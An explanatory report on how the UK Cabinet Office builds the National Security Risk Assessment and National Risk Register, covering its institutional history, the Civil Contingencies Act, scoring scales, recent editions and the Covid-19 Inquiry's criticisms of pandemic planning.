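# The UK National Risk Register and artificial intelligence: how the Cabinet Office assesses national risks

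## The Cabinet Office unit and what it is responsible for

A national risk assessment is a government's account of the emergencies that could seriously harm a country, with a judgement of how likely each one is and how bad it would be. Governments use it to decide what to plan for and where to spend money before emergencies happen. In the United Kingdom, this is the job of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. It runs the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country, and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register (NRR, or "the register"), which first appeared in 2008. *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), the Cabinet Office's press notice for the current edition, describes the register as a planning tool for professionals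 and warns against reading it as a prediction.

Each entry describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk after assessors exclude highly unlikely extremes. Officials score and plan for this scenario.

The NSRA and the register deal with acute risks, which are discrete, time-limited events that call for an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are continuous, long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. The Resilience Action Plan (UK Government, 2025) gives examples of how chronic risks affect acute ones. Climate change makes floods and wildfires more frequent and more severe, and competition for critical minerals could lead to conflict abroad, raising the chance of an attack on a British ally. Since July 2025 the government has published a separate Chronic Risks Analysis covering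 26 chronic risks, including artificial intelligence.

Every risk in the NSRA has a lead government department, which assesses the risk and leads preparation for it. The Cabinet Office is therefore the lead department for few of the risks in its own assessment, and much of the argument about whether the system works concerns this division of responsibility.

### From the Civil Contingencies Secretariat to the COBR Directorate

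Tony Blair's government created the Civil Contingencies Secretariat in the Cabinet Office in July 2001, after three emergencies that cut across departmental boundaries. Protesters blockaded fuel depots in September 2000, severe floods followed that autumn, and foot-and-mouth disease broke out among livestock in February 2001. The Home Office, then responsible for emergency planning, had been using Cold War arrangements that assumed an attack by a foreign power. The new secretariat was to look at hazards of every kind from the centre of government.

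It lasted in that form for two decades. In 2022 the Cabinet Office split it into a Resilience Directorate, which took on risk assessment and long-term preparation, and a COBR Unit, which took on the management of crises as they happened. COBR (usually "COBRA" in newspapers) is the central government machinery for managing a crisis, and is named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. Peers debated the change on 12 January 2023. One speaker welcomed the dedicated directorate, a new head of resilience and the return of a resilience sub-committee of the National Security Council, the ministerial committee on security (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023).

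In 2025 the Cabinet Office rejoined the two halves as the COBR Directorate, and the Resilience Directorate no longer exists as a separate unit. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the first annual implementation report on that plan, says the merger supports "a pivot to practical delivery". When Roger Hargreaves, the senior official in charge, gave evidence to the House of Lords National Resilience Committee in July 2026, the transcript, *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), still used the unit's old name, listing him as "Director, Civil Contingencies Secretariat".

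The merger has a drawback that the Cabinet Office does not discuss in its report. A separate directorate gives long-term planners some protection from being pulled into immediate crises, which have been frequent. Between summer 2025 and June 2026, COBR supported the response to two spells of extreme heat, a run of winter storms, terrorist attacks in Manchester and Golders Green, a meningitis outbreak in Kent, a hantavirus outbreak aboard the ship *MV Hondius* and the effects of war in the Middle East. Baroness Coussins, who chaired the Lords committee, told the government that several witnesses thought the system emphasised response and recovery over planning. Their complaint was about the system as a whole, so it cannot be attributed to the merger, but a merged unit would probably have to guard against the same weakness.

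Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and has since reorganised the centre of government again. Core Cabinet Office functions that serve the Prime Minister and Cabinet are moving into a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and responsibility for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, is moving to the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet on these changes, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), does not mention the COBR Directorate. The Cabinet Office was still issuing resilience guidance under its own name in late November.

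### The Civil Contingencies Act 2004

The secretariat's first large piece of work was the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which replaced civil defence legislation from 1948 and an emergency powers statute from 1920. The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in a place in the UK, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security.

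Part 1 puts duties on two groups of local bodies. Category 1 responders are the organisations at the core of most emergencies: the police, fire and ambulance services, local authorities, NHS bodies and the Environment Agency. They must assess the risk of emergencies in their area, write plans, make sure they can keep working through a disruption, warn and inform the public, share information, and cooperate with one another. Local authorities must also advise businesses and voluntary organisations on staying open. Category 2 responders, which include electricity, gas, water, telephone and transport companies, have the lighter duties of cooperating and sharing information. The Met Office and the Coal Authority were added to Category 2 more recently, the Coal Authority because old mine workings can cause sinkholes.

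Part 2 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations when existing law would not be enough. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or within seven days if Parliament does not approve them. No government has yet used these powers.

The Act puts no general duty on Whitehall departments to assess national risks or plan for them. The lead department model, the NSRA and the register all rest on government policy, so a later government could change them without going to Parliament.

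Ministers must review the Act every five years, and the current review is due to report in March 2027. Its public consultation, the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* (2026), ran from 14 July to 5 October 2026. Ministers' starting view was that the Act was broadly fit for purpose, and they proposed giving regional mayors a formal role in emergencies. Hargreaves told the National Resilience Committee that officials were also looking at two gaps on the business side: some critical national infrastructure falls outside any regulator's powers, and a company can make a decision that is rational for itself but leaves the public exposed to an emergency. The review might therefore extend the law's reach over business, but ministers and officials have so far put forward nothing that would impose duties on central departments.

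### Departments, the centre and the local forums

The Cabinet Office sets the method for assessing risks, brings the results together and coordinates planning across government. Departments are responsible for individual risks, and local bodies plan for the effects those risks would have in their area.

The Cabinet Office's *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2011) is a public list of which department leads on which risk. Officials last updated it on 26 November 2026 and published the Cabinet Office's *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026) the same day. The set is 79 pages of guidance on what a lead department should do at each stage, from identifying a risk to recovering from it.

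Dame Angela Eagle, then Security Minister, defended the model before the Lords committee. She argued that the department that deals with a sector every day has the people who know it and its companies, while a national emergency agency would have to prepare for everything without that specialist knowledge. Hargreaves added that once a separate body exists for emergencies, everybody else stops treating them as part of the job. Both arguments have force, but the model also means that the department responsible for preparing for a risk writes the assessment of how serious it is, and departments will initially use the new guidance to assess themselves. Panels of outside experts review the risk assessments, but outside scrutiny of the plans is newer. The Cabinet Office piloted independent panels for the gravest crises in December 2025 and has yet to launch the full programme.

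The government has already made one large exception, for emergencies that could affect the whole of society at once. In these, the Cabinet Office now takes a leading role alongside the lead department. Hargreaves called this arrangement "co-ownership" and said the government decided on it after Covid-19.

Below the national level, England has 38 Local Resilience Forums, each covering a police force area. The Category 1 and 2 responders in each area meet in their forum to assess risks and agree plans. The forums are not legal entities. Ministers considered making them so when the 2004 Act was going through Parliament but decided against it. Hargreaves still thinks they were right, because the members would hand their responsibilities to the new body. Eagle gave an example from the pandemic of what local knowledge can add. Central government expected 8,000 or 9,000 people in the Wirral to need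 to shield at home, but the true number was three or four times as high, and local organisations found them.

The forums work to the Cabinet Office's *National Resilience Standards for Local Resilience Forums (LRFs)* (2020) and assess themselves against them. A peer review scheme was piloted in spring 2026. The government is funding stronger leadership, including a Chief Resilience Officer, in each of five trailblazer areas (Northumbria, Cumbria, Greater Manchester, Suffolk and London). Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland make their own arrangements for devolved matters. The Welsh Government, for instance, keeps a classified risk register that adapts the NSRA to Welsh conditions.

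Three national services support this work. The National Situation Centre in the Cabinet Office gathers data and analysis for ministers and officials during a crisis. The UK Resilience Academy, which opened in 2025 as the successor to the Emergency Planning College, trains up to 4,000 people a year from public bodies and companies. Emergency Alerts sends warnings to every compatible mobile phone in an area where lives are at risk. According to Hargreaves, it has reached one person in six in a real emergency.

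### Plans and ministers since 2022

Successive governments have set out their commitments in three documents. The Resilience Framework of December 2022 promised the head of resilience and the dedicated directorate, a training academy, an annual statement to Parliament and firmer ownership of risks by departments. The next government's Resilience Action Plan of July 2025 set three objectives for the Parliament: to assess continuously how resilient the country is, to help the whole of society prepare, and to strengthen the public bodies that respond to emergencies. It also promised to publish the Chronic Risks Analysis. The implementation report of July 2026 added dated promises, including a public preparedness campaign, energy and transport resilience strategies before the end of the year and a national home defence exercise in 2027. The campaign began in October, and the promised guidance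 for departments came out in November.

Oliver Dowden was the minister responsible for the Framework, as Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, the title usually held by the senior minister in the Cabinet Office. Pat McFadden held the same title from July 2024 and published the Action Plan. Darren Jones followed in September 2025 and, as Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, gave the annual resilience statement on 14 July 2026. Six days later Burnham named a new cabinet. The Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) shows that Louise Haigh took charge of the Cabinet Office as Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster and First Secretary of State. Judging by those titles, she is probably now the cabinet minister responsible for resilience.

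The Security Minister speaks for the government on resilience day to day, and that post has also changed hands. Eagle took it on 12 June 2026, jointly in the Home Office and the Cabinet Office, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial appointments* (2026). By 22 October, Dan Jarvis, who had first become Security Minister in 2024, held the post again. He launched the public campaign in the Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026).

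In November the Lords National Resilience Committee published *Are we ready?* (2026), in which it found dozens of resilience plans and bodies, most of them unconnected, and a lack of overall leadership. The committee's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) lists its recommendations, which include a cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, a Chief Resilience Officer at the top rank of the civil service and a statutory footing for the local forums. Eagle had rejected the first of these in July, arguing that a minister who also deals with terrorism and organised crime is better placed to see how risks connect. That is a fair argument for a broad job, but it does not address the problem of continuity. Eagle had been in post for a month when she made it, and the government changed four days later.

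## How a risk is assessed and placed on the register

The government explains most of the procedure for assessing a risk in the register itself. An internal guide, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released as evidence, describes the first steps more fully. The guide was written when the Civil Contingencies Secretariat still ran the process, and some details have changed since, but departments still do the work in much the same order.

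### Choosing the risks

Departments keep their own risk registers, with far more entries than the NSRA could hold. The guide gives four tests for choosing which risks belong in the national assessment. The risk must be an emergency as defined by the Civil Contingencies Act or a serious threat to national security. It must be plausible, which generally means at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year or, for an attack, credible evidence that someone has the intent and capability to carry it out and that the UK is vulnerable to it. Its effects must be bad enough to require a major response. Finally, it should represent a whole type of emergency, because officials do not want a list of scenarios with nearly the same consequences.

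A department that wants to add a risk writes a rationale and cites evidence, such as lessons from an exercise, new research or a change in what an attacker can do. Under the guide, a cross-government steering group then discussed the proposal. Its members asked whether the scenario had consequences that no other entry covered, whether it was much more likely than entries with similar consequences, and where it would probably fall on the final matrix. Proposals that fell short went onto a list of "risks under review". A proposal could fall short because there was too little evidence to assess the risk, so even a very serious risk could fail if it had no precedent.

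Because of these tests, the NSRA covers only a sample of risks. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) explains that this sample is meant to represent the wider risk landscape and give planners a basis for preparing for common consequences. A risk's absence from the register therefore does not show that the government considers it negligible.

Once officials accept a risk, its lead department scores it, though the department has not always set every score alone. Under an earlier version of the method, also released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre agreed the scores for terrorists' intent and capability, and the Centre for Cyber Assessments did the same for cyber attacks.

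### Writing the scenario

The department next writes the reasonable worst-case scenario. It draws on past events, data and intelligence, and it may consult its chief scientific adviser, other agencies, companies and academics. According to the guide, everyone must use the same kind of scenario because officials could otherwise end up comparing the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. Leaving out the extremes also keeps the cost of preparation in proportion. The published method sets no numerical threshold between plausible and "highly unlikely" scenarios, so the department and its advisers must use their judgement.

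A scenario is quite specific. The 2026 scenario for river flooding is a two-week flood in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. The department writes more than one scenario for a risk when the effects or the planning would differ too much for a single one to cover. Flooding has separate scenarios for the coast, rivers and surface water, and electricity failure has a national and a regional version.

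The scores that follow apply to the scenario rather than to the risk in general. Power cuts are common, but the register gives a national power outage a low likelihood because the scenario is the failure of the whole system.

### Scoring likelihood and impact

Likelihood is the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the assessment period, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for attacks. For a flood or a rail crash, the lead department estimates the chance from data, modelling and expert analysis. For an attack, assessors weigh the attacker's intent against the attacker's capability and the target's vulnerability, and turn the result into a percentage. They use the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment yardstick, a standard intelligence scale that matches phrases such as "remote chance" to numerical ranges.

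The department then converts the percentage into a score from 1 to 5 and scores impact on a separate scale from 1 to 5. The impact thresholds below are the same in the 2023 register and the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025).

| Score | Likelihood in the period | Impact label | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | tens of millions |
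| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | above 25% | Catastrophic | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

The likelihood and impact scales are both roughly logarithmic. The upper limit of each band is about five times that of the band below for likelihood and deaths, and ten times for cost. This lets officials show very different risks on one chart. The top likelihood band starts as low as 25% because the government considers every risk in the NSRA relatively unlikely.

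The "catastrophic" band covers events that cause more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or costs in the tens of billions of pounds. It has no upper limit, so an event that killed 2,000 people and one that killed two million would both score 5 for deaths.

Deaths and cost are only two of many indicators. Assessors look at seven dimensions of harm:

- human welfare, which covers deaths, injuries, illness, evacuation and shelter
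- behaviour, including public outrage
- essential services, from transport and water to schools and banking
- the economy
- the environment
- security, including the police, the armed forces and the courts
- international relations and order

After Covid-19, the government added an indicator for its own ability to deliver services and revised the indicators for disruption to education and children's services. Assessors mainly count the effects within the UK, even when the event happens abroad.

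Each dimension gets a score from 0 to 5, and officials combine the seven scores into one, but they have not published a formula. The 2023 register refers only to combining the scores, while the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes the overall score as driven by the most severe consequences. Under the 2026 description, a very high score on one dimension could be enough for a risk to be rated catastrophic.

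### Expert challenge, the matrix and publication

Panels of outside and government experts then review the department's work for gaps, uncertainties and inconsistent scores. The UK government (2025) reported in a July update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry that it had set up five standing panels under a new Expert Advisory Programme and expected three more by early 2026. Their subjects include human welfare, behavioural science, security and essential services, and one panel considers people who are especially vulnerable in an emergency. Each has an independent chair.

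The Prime Minister and a sub-committee of the National Security Council used to give final approval to the National Risk Assessment, a forerunner of today's NSRA, according to another internal document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

Officials plot each finished assessment on a matrix, with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. They also give the scores a confidence rating, which depends on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside events that could change the scores. On a risk's own page, lines extending from its dot show the uncertainty, but the combined matrix leaves these lines out.

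The matrix treats each scenario as a single event, and departments record connections between them in words. Linked risks share a cause or cause one another, as when a severe storm makes river flooding more likely. Compound risks have separate causes but make each other worse, as when heavy snow arrives during a fuel shortage. In *National Security*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, Jarvis (2026) said that the government encourages policy makers to identify both kinds of risk at every update.

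Before publication, officials remove material that could harm national security or reveal commercial secrets. They omit some risks and merge others. For example, conventional attacks on gas, electricity, fuel and civil nuclear sites share one dot on the risk matrix, placed at the average of their scores. This protects the details of each risk but also hides how serious the worst one is. A few scenarios, including a conventional attack on the UK mainland, had a page in the 2023 and 2025 editions but were not plotted on the matrix.

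### The pandemic entry of 2026

The pandemic entry shows how the steps work in practice. The scenario is an outbreak of "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a pathogen not yet identified. Up to half the population falls ill with symptoms, and health and social care services face much greater demand for several years. Before 2023 the scenario assumed an illness like influenza. The Cabinet Office says its approach now covers all five routes of transmission.

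A pandemic counts as a non-malicious risk, so its likelihood is scored over five years. Its score is 4, which means there is a 1 in 20 to 1 in 4 chance that a pandemic this bad will begin by about 2031.

The impact score is 5, which the scenario reaches easily. If half of the UK's roughly 69 million people had symptoms, the disease would pass the threshold of 1,000 deaths by killing about one in every 34,000 of them, or 0.003%. Seasonal flu is far deadlier than that. A pandemic on this scale would score 5 for deaths whether it was mild or devastating, so a hospital or council planning for one needs the details of the scenario much more than the score.

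### Five years for accidents, two for attacks

The government says it uses different time horizons because it can assess hazards such as floods with confidence over five years, while attackers change their plans and abilities too quickly for that. It also says the shared 1 to 5 scale allows like-for-like comparison between the two kinds of risk, but the different horizons complicate that comparison.

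If a scenario has the same chance, p, of happening in any year, and the years are independent, the chance P that it happens at least once in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Solving for p gives the yearly chance behind each score, p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

| Likelihood score | Yearly chance, accident or natural hazard (five years) | Yearly chance, attack (two years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.04% | below 0.1% |
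| 2 | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 5 | above 5.6% | above 13.4% |

An attack is about two and a half times as likely in a given year as an accident with the same score. Suppose a flood and a cyber attack each have a 2% chance of happening in any given year. The flood's chance over five years is 9.6%, which scores 4, while the cyber attack's chance over two years is just under 4%, which scores 3. A reader of the matrix would wrongly conclude that the flood was more likely.

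The distortion is limited because it never exceeds one score and the chance of an attack is rarely constant from year to year. But the distortion always makes attacks look less likely, relative to accidents, than they are.

The horizons also affect comparisons over time. The 2022 assessment, on which the 2023 register is based, extended the horizon for non-malicious risks from two years to five. A hazard with a 3% chance over two years has about a 7% chance over five, so its score could have risen from 3 to 4 even if the hazard itself had not changed.

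### What the scores are used for

The government draws on the scenarios and their scores to produce a set of classified figures, the National Resilience Planning Assumptions. These describe the consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of electricity, and how large each could be. A storm, a cyber attack and a technical fault can all cut off the power, and hospitals need generators in each case. Planning for shared consequences also gives the government some protection against emergencies it did not foresee.

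To deal with these consequences, the government maintains 23 response capabilities. The National Capabilities Assessment measures how prepared the government is in each capability for the scenarios in the planning assumptions. In 2026 it had a dedicated red team for the first time, supported by the Government Office for Science, to challenge the assessors' conclusions. Outsiders cannot see the results, although they can see how serious the government thinks a risk is. The Cabinet Office reports that it is acting on "systemic findings" but has not said what they were.

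A parallel exercise for the local forums began in September 2024 with evacuation and shelter, community resilience and local coordination. It has since covered subjects such as fuel disruption, cyber attacks, water supply and excess deaths.

The scores also influence which emergencies the government rehearses. If an update substantially raises a risk's impact score, officials mark that risk as a priority for the National Exercising Programme. Local planners use the scales too. For example, Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026) places local risks in the same five likelihood bands.

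### The editions from 2008 to 2026

The government published the first register in 2008 and new editions in 2010, 2012, 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2020. Until 2019 they were based on the classified National Risk Assessment, which covered domestic emergencies. The government then merged it with a separate assessment of national security risks to create the current NSRA. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2020) was the first public version of the merged assessment. It still included long-term problems such as serious and organised crime, which officials have since reclassified as chronic risks and moved out of the register.

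The 2023 edition changed the register more, following the structure, content and method of the classified assessment for the first time. It covered 89 risks under nine themes, and officials left information out only for a specific reason. They had finished the full assessment behind it in autumn 2022, using 25,000 pieces of data. Companies and local planners could now see a scenario for nearly every risk and the capabilities needed to respond to it.

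The government used to reassess all its risks together every few years. It now uses rolling updates, in which departments revise individual risks as the evidence changes. The edition of 16 January 2025 was the first to reflect this, and its changes were modest. It still listed 89 risks, and only three of the eleven entries in its table of key changes were new scores. Disruption to global oil trade routes was rated more likely, conventional attacks on infrastructure were rated less likely, and the impact of an African swine fever outbreak rose from limited to moderate.

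The edition of 14 July 2026 changed more. It has 87 standalone risks and 8 "linked scenarios", a term the accompanying guide does not define, for a total of 95. The government announced seven risks as new, and the guide also names seven:

- a failure of digital resilience, based on the global IT outage of July 2024
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- disruption to data infrastructure from other causes
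- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- interference in the democratic process
- significant disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the National Gas Transmission Network

Officials also removed the entry on disruption to Russian gas supplies because the UK has reduced its dependence on them, Defence Online (2026) reported. Adding seven entries to the previous 89 and removing one gives the new total of 95. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* lists one more new scenario, a cyber attack on police systems. If that is a separate entry, officials must have removed or merged another.

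The most striking change was to an old risk, the failure of water infrastructure or loss of drinking water. The January 2025 matrix showed its impact as minor, the lowest of five scores, and the July 2026 matrix showed it as catastrophic. The government says further analysis showed much worse effects on essential services than it had expected. Water failure and a pandemic are now the only two risks with both a catastrophic impact and a high likelihood, a pairing highlighted by the Business Continuity Institute, a professional body, in *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026). The infrastructure presumably did not become that much more fragile in eighteen months, so for almost three years anyone who used the register to decide what to prepare for had been working from a score that the government now considers far too low.

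## Failures on the gravest risks and what was changed

### What officials assumed before Covid-19

For a decade before Covid-19, the government ranked a pandemic among the most serious risks to the UK, but it considered too few kinds of pandemic. In *Module 1 report*, the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19, the inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett (2024), found that officials had consistently used only two scenarios for human infectious disease: an influenza pandemic and an "emerging infectious disease", meaning a new infection other than influenza. They assumed that the second would stay small.

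| Assessment | Influenza pandemic | Emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths, half the population ill | 200 deaths, 2,000 casualties |
| 2016 | 750,000 deaths, 30 million ill | 101–1,000 deaths, 2,000–10,000 casualties |
| 2019 | 820,000 deaths, 32.8 million ill | 200 deaths, 2,000 casualties |

By June 2023 the UK had recorded about 22 million cases of Covid-19 and more than 225,000 deaths involving the disease. The death toll was over a thousand times that in the 2019 scenario for a new infection, but little more than a quarter of that in the influenza scenario. Planners therefore already had a disaster larger than Covid-19 to prepare for. The comparison is rough because the influenza figures assumed no countermeasures, while lockdowns and vaccines reduced Covid-19 deaths.

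The low figures for a new infection came from the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, another coronavirus. In 2013 an expert committee advised the Department of Health that a similar outbreak was "likely", and that the committee could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The department still used such an outbreak as its worst case. Officials could have spotted this error at the time, because a worst case should be worse than what experts think will probably happen.

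The department also assumed that basic contact tracing would bring a new infection under control, and that nothing would slow influenza. Officials therefore had no scenario for a new disease that spread nationwide but that the government could still suppress. In successive assessments from 2008 to 2019, they wrote that the department had a national plan for SARS. Hallett asked for the plan, but the government never provided one, and she was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

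Several witnesses told her that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen. She rejected this because SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown what coronaviruses could do. One of her expert witnesses said a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. But she accepted that nobody could reasonably expect the UK to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale.

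### Exercise Cygnus and what was left undone

In October 2016 Public Health England, then the national health protection agency, ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. It was meant to test systems "to the extreme", according to the UK government's *Annex A* (2020). More than 950 people took part, from 13 departments, the NHS, the devolved administrations, eight local resilience forums and six prisons. Most worked from their usual offices by telephone and email, and ministers and officials held four simulated COBR meetings. The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that could infect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths, with a vaccine ordered but not yet delivered.

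Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the official report on the exercise, contains 22 lessons. The evaluators thought the command structures were sound but judged the UK's plans, policies and capability "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Nobody had an overview of the response. The 2011 national influenza strategy mentioned some plans and organisations that no longer existed. Participants considered mass burials and the rationing of NHS care without knowing how the public would react. Local responders doubted that social care could take the patients hospitals planned to discharge.

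The exercise started in week seven of the simulated outbreak, so nobody practised stopping the disease from spreading. Only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums in England and Wales took part. The Local Government Association did not get the report until 2020, after another body had gone to court.

Ministers discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017 at a sub-committee of the National Security Council. They agreed that officials should consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics and look at more radical ways to control transmission. Hallett found that they did not mention the main conclusion of Cygnus, and the sub-committee never met again. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board took on the follow-up work but left all three ideas out of its plan. It did not meet for a year from November 2018, while officials worked on Operation Yellowhammer,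 the government's preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, told the Inquiry that Yellowhammer had made the UK "match fit" for Covid-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy. The Inquiry also heard evidence that Yellowhammer had improved medicine stockpiles and officials' understanding of supply chains. But Hallett concluded that the board would have missed its 2018 deadline even without Yellowhammer.

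Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise held eight months before Cygnus, was closer to what happened in 2020. Health officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS with 50 confirmed cases. They discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its 2015 outbreak, and agreed on 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The Department of Health never assigned the actions to anyone, and those two were not completed.

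### The Inquiry's verdict on risk assessment

Hallett found five flaws in how the government had assessed risk. The government relied on a single pandemic scenario, and it planned to cope with illness and death rather than prevent them. It gave too little thought to how one emergency can set off others, or to long-term risks and the people most vulnerable to them. It also did not connect its assessment to the laboratories, staff and systems the country would need. She recommended a new method to correct all five flaws.

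Others had made many of the same points in 2021. The Royal Academy of Engineering carried out the first external review of the NSRA, at the government's request. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, published *Future Proof*, which called for a government chief risk officer and better preparation for extreme risks. In December, the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. The committee had read a non-public version of the NSRA and concluded that it was not rigorous enough to justify the confidence placed in it.

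### One scenario for each risk

A single scenario gives planners a sense of how big an emergency could be, but little idea of how it might vary. Influenza spreads through the air, cholera through water and Zika through mosquitoes, and each needs different defences. After reviewing the response to swine flu, Dame Deirdre Hine warned in 2010 that people could mistake a reasonable worst-case scenario for a prediction. In 2021, the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended a range of scenarios for every risk.

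Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that the Secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity" to plan for multiple pandemic scenarios. Limited capacity is a real constraint when there are almost a hundred risks to assess, but it is a weaker excuse when the risk is a pandemic, which the government already considered one of its gravest.

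The government broadened its pandemic scenario in the 2022 assessment, but it has been slower to change the method for all risks. In July 2025 it promised to review the method and said it had begun work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on piloting an alternative, in which assessors would look at the country's ability to respond to a wider range of scenarios. The Cabinet Office reported in July 2026 that the review was considering multiple scenarios and that changes would follow from 2027. It has not committed to adopting multiple scenarios, and if it does adopt them, the change will come more than five years after the Academy's advice.

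Separate scenarios also make it easy to miss how emergencies combine. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told Hammond in July 2019 that the NSRA did not capture these combinations well enough. The government's response can also add to the damage. GDP fell by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of lockdown. In 2022, a government board noted that officials still had no full risk assessment for such measures.

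The Cabinet Office has since built a digital version of the NSRA, the Risk and Insights Navigator, which lets officials examine connections between risks. It expected users in other departments to start joining in July 2026. In November the National Resilience Committee still found that resilience plans were largely out of date, because they dealt with one crisis at a time.

### A short horizon

Before 2019, the government looked five years ahead when it assessed domestic emergencies and twenty years ahead in a separate assessment of national security risks. It merged the two assessments in 2019 and shortened the period to about two years. In 2022 it restored the five-year period for risks other than attacks.

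The horizon makes little difference for a hazard that is equally likely every year, because the chance over twenty years can be worked out from the chance over five. It matters much more when a risk is growing, or when preparations take longer than five years. In those cases, a danger that is remote today may get a low score until it is too late to prepare for it.

The Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee criticised the government in 2021 for failing to account for chronic and long-term risks. The government responded to this kind of criticism with the Chronic Risks Analysis, its first public analysis of such risks, but this is separate from the matrix officials use to compare emergencies. Lord Bird's Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill, a proposed remedy, would have made public bodies consider the interests of future generations, but it lapsed in 2022.

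### Unlikely disasters

The same committee found a bias against unlikely, high-impact risks and argued that governments have little incentive to spend money on disasters that may never happen. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the Covid-19 Inquiry that focusing on likelihood was a mistake, because a very unlikely event can still have huge effects. The Royal Academy of Engineering wanted decisions based on impact and preparedness instead, and Hallett agreed.

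The bias seems to come more from what the government did with very unlikely risks after they qualified for entry than from the threshold itself. In 2014 and 2016 officials excluded risks with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years, or about 1 in 100,000 a year, so very unlikely events could still qualify. The 2019 threshold was similar. The pandemic is weak evidence of this bias, because officials thought a pandemic was fairly likely and still failed to prepare.

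The critics must still give some weight to likelihood, because no government can prepare equally for every possible disaster. The government has moved some way towards the critics' position by treating the gravest emergencies as a separate group, which it calls catastrophic or whole-system risks. It says the Cabinet Office has written a central operational plan for each one, with thresholds for taking over the response, and co-chairs several boards that oversee them. A national power outage is in this group despite its low likelihood score.

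### A top band with no upper limit

The government's impact scale makes it hard to tell how much worse one catastrophe is than another, because every event with more than 1,000 deaths scores 5. If the scale continued past 5 in the same fivefold steps, Covid-19 would score 8 for deaths, the 2019 influenza scenario would score 9, and an event that killed half the UK's population would score 11.

Suppose one disaster has a 10% chance of happening in five years and would kill 2,000 people, while another has a 0.1% chance and would kill a million. The expected number of deaths is 200 for the first and 1,000 for the second. Both score 5 for impact, but the first scores 4 for likelihood and the second scores 1. Anyone who set priorities from the matrix would therefore rank the first disaster higher, even though the second has five times as many expected deaths.

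The Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee made a broader version of this criticism, warning that the government's scoring of likelihood and impact could be misleading when it set priorities. There is a practical case for a cap, because an emergency that kills several thousand people will already need a national response, and planners can find the numbers in the scenario itself. But a minister deciding how much to spend on prevention needs to know how far beyond the threshold a disaster would go.

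Hallett argued that whole-system emergencies belong in a wholly different category from other risks. The government's separate arrangements for them partly reflect this, but they do not let the public compare the risks within the group. The Cabinet Office has given three aims for its review of the method: to include its new guidance on vulnerable people, to make the analysis robust and to consider multiple scenarios. A longer impact scale could be part of making the analysis robust, but the Cabinet Office has not mentioned one.

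### High scores without preparation

Professor Sir Mark Walport, Vallance's predecessor, told the Prime Minister in October 2013 that departments used the National Risk Assessment fairly well to handle emergencies but only "variably" to prevent them. He raised the problem with the Cabinet Office twice in 2014, and later told the Inquiry he had begun "to sound like a broken record". Influenza was at the top of the register throughout this period, but the country still had no system for testing and tracing people on a large scale.

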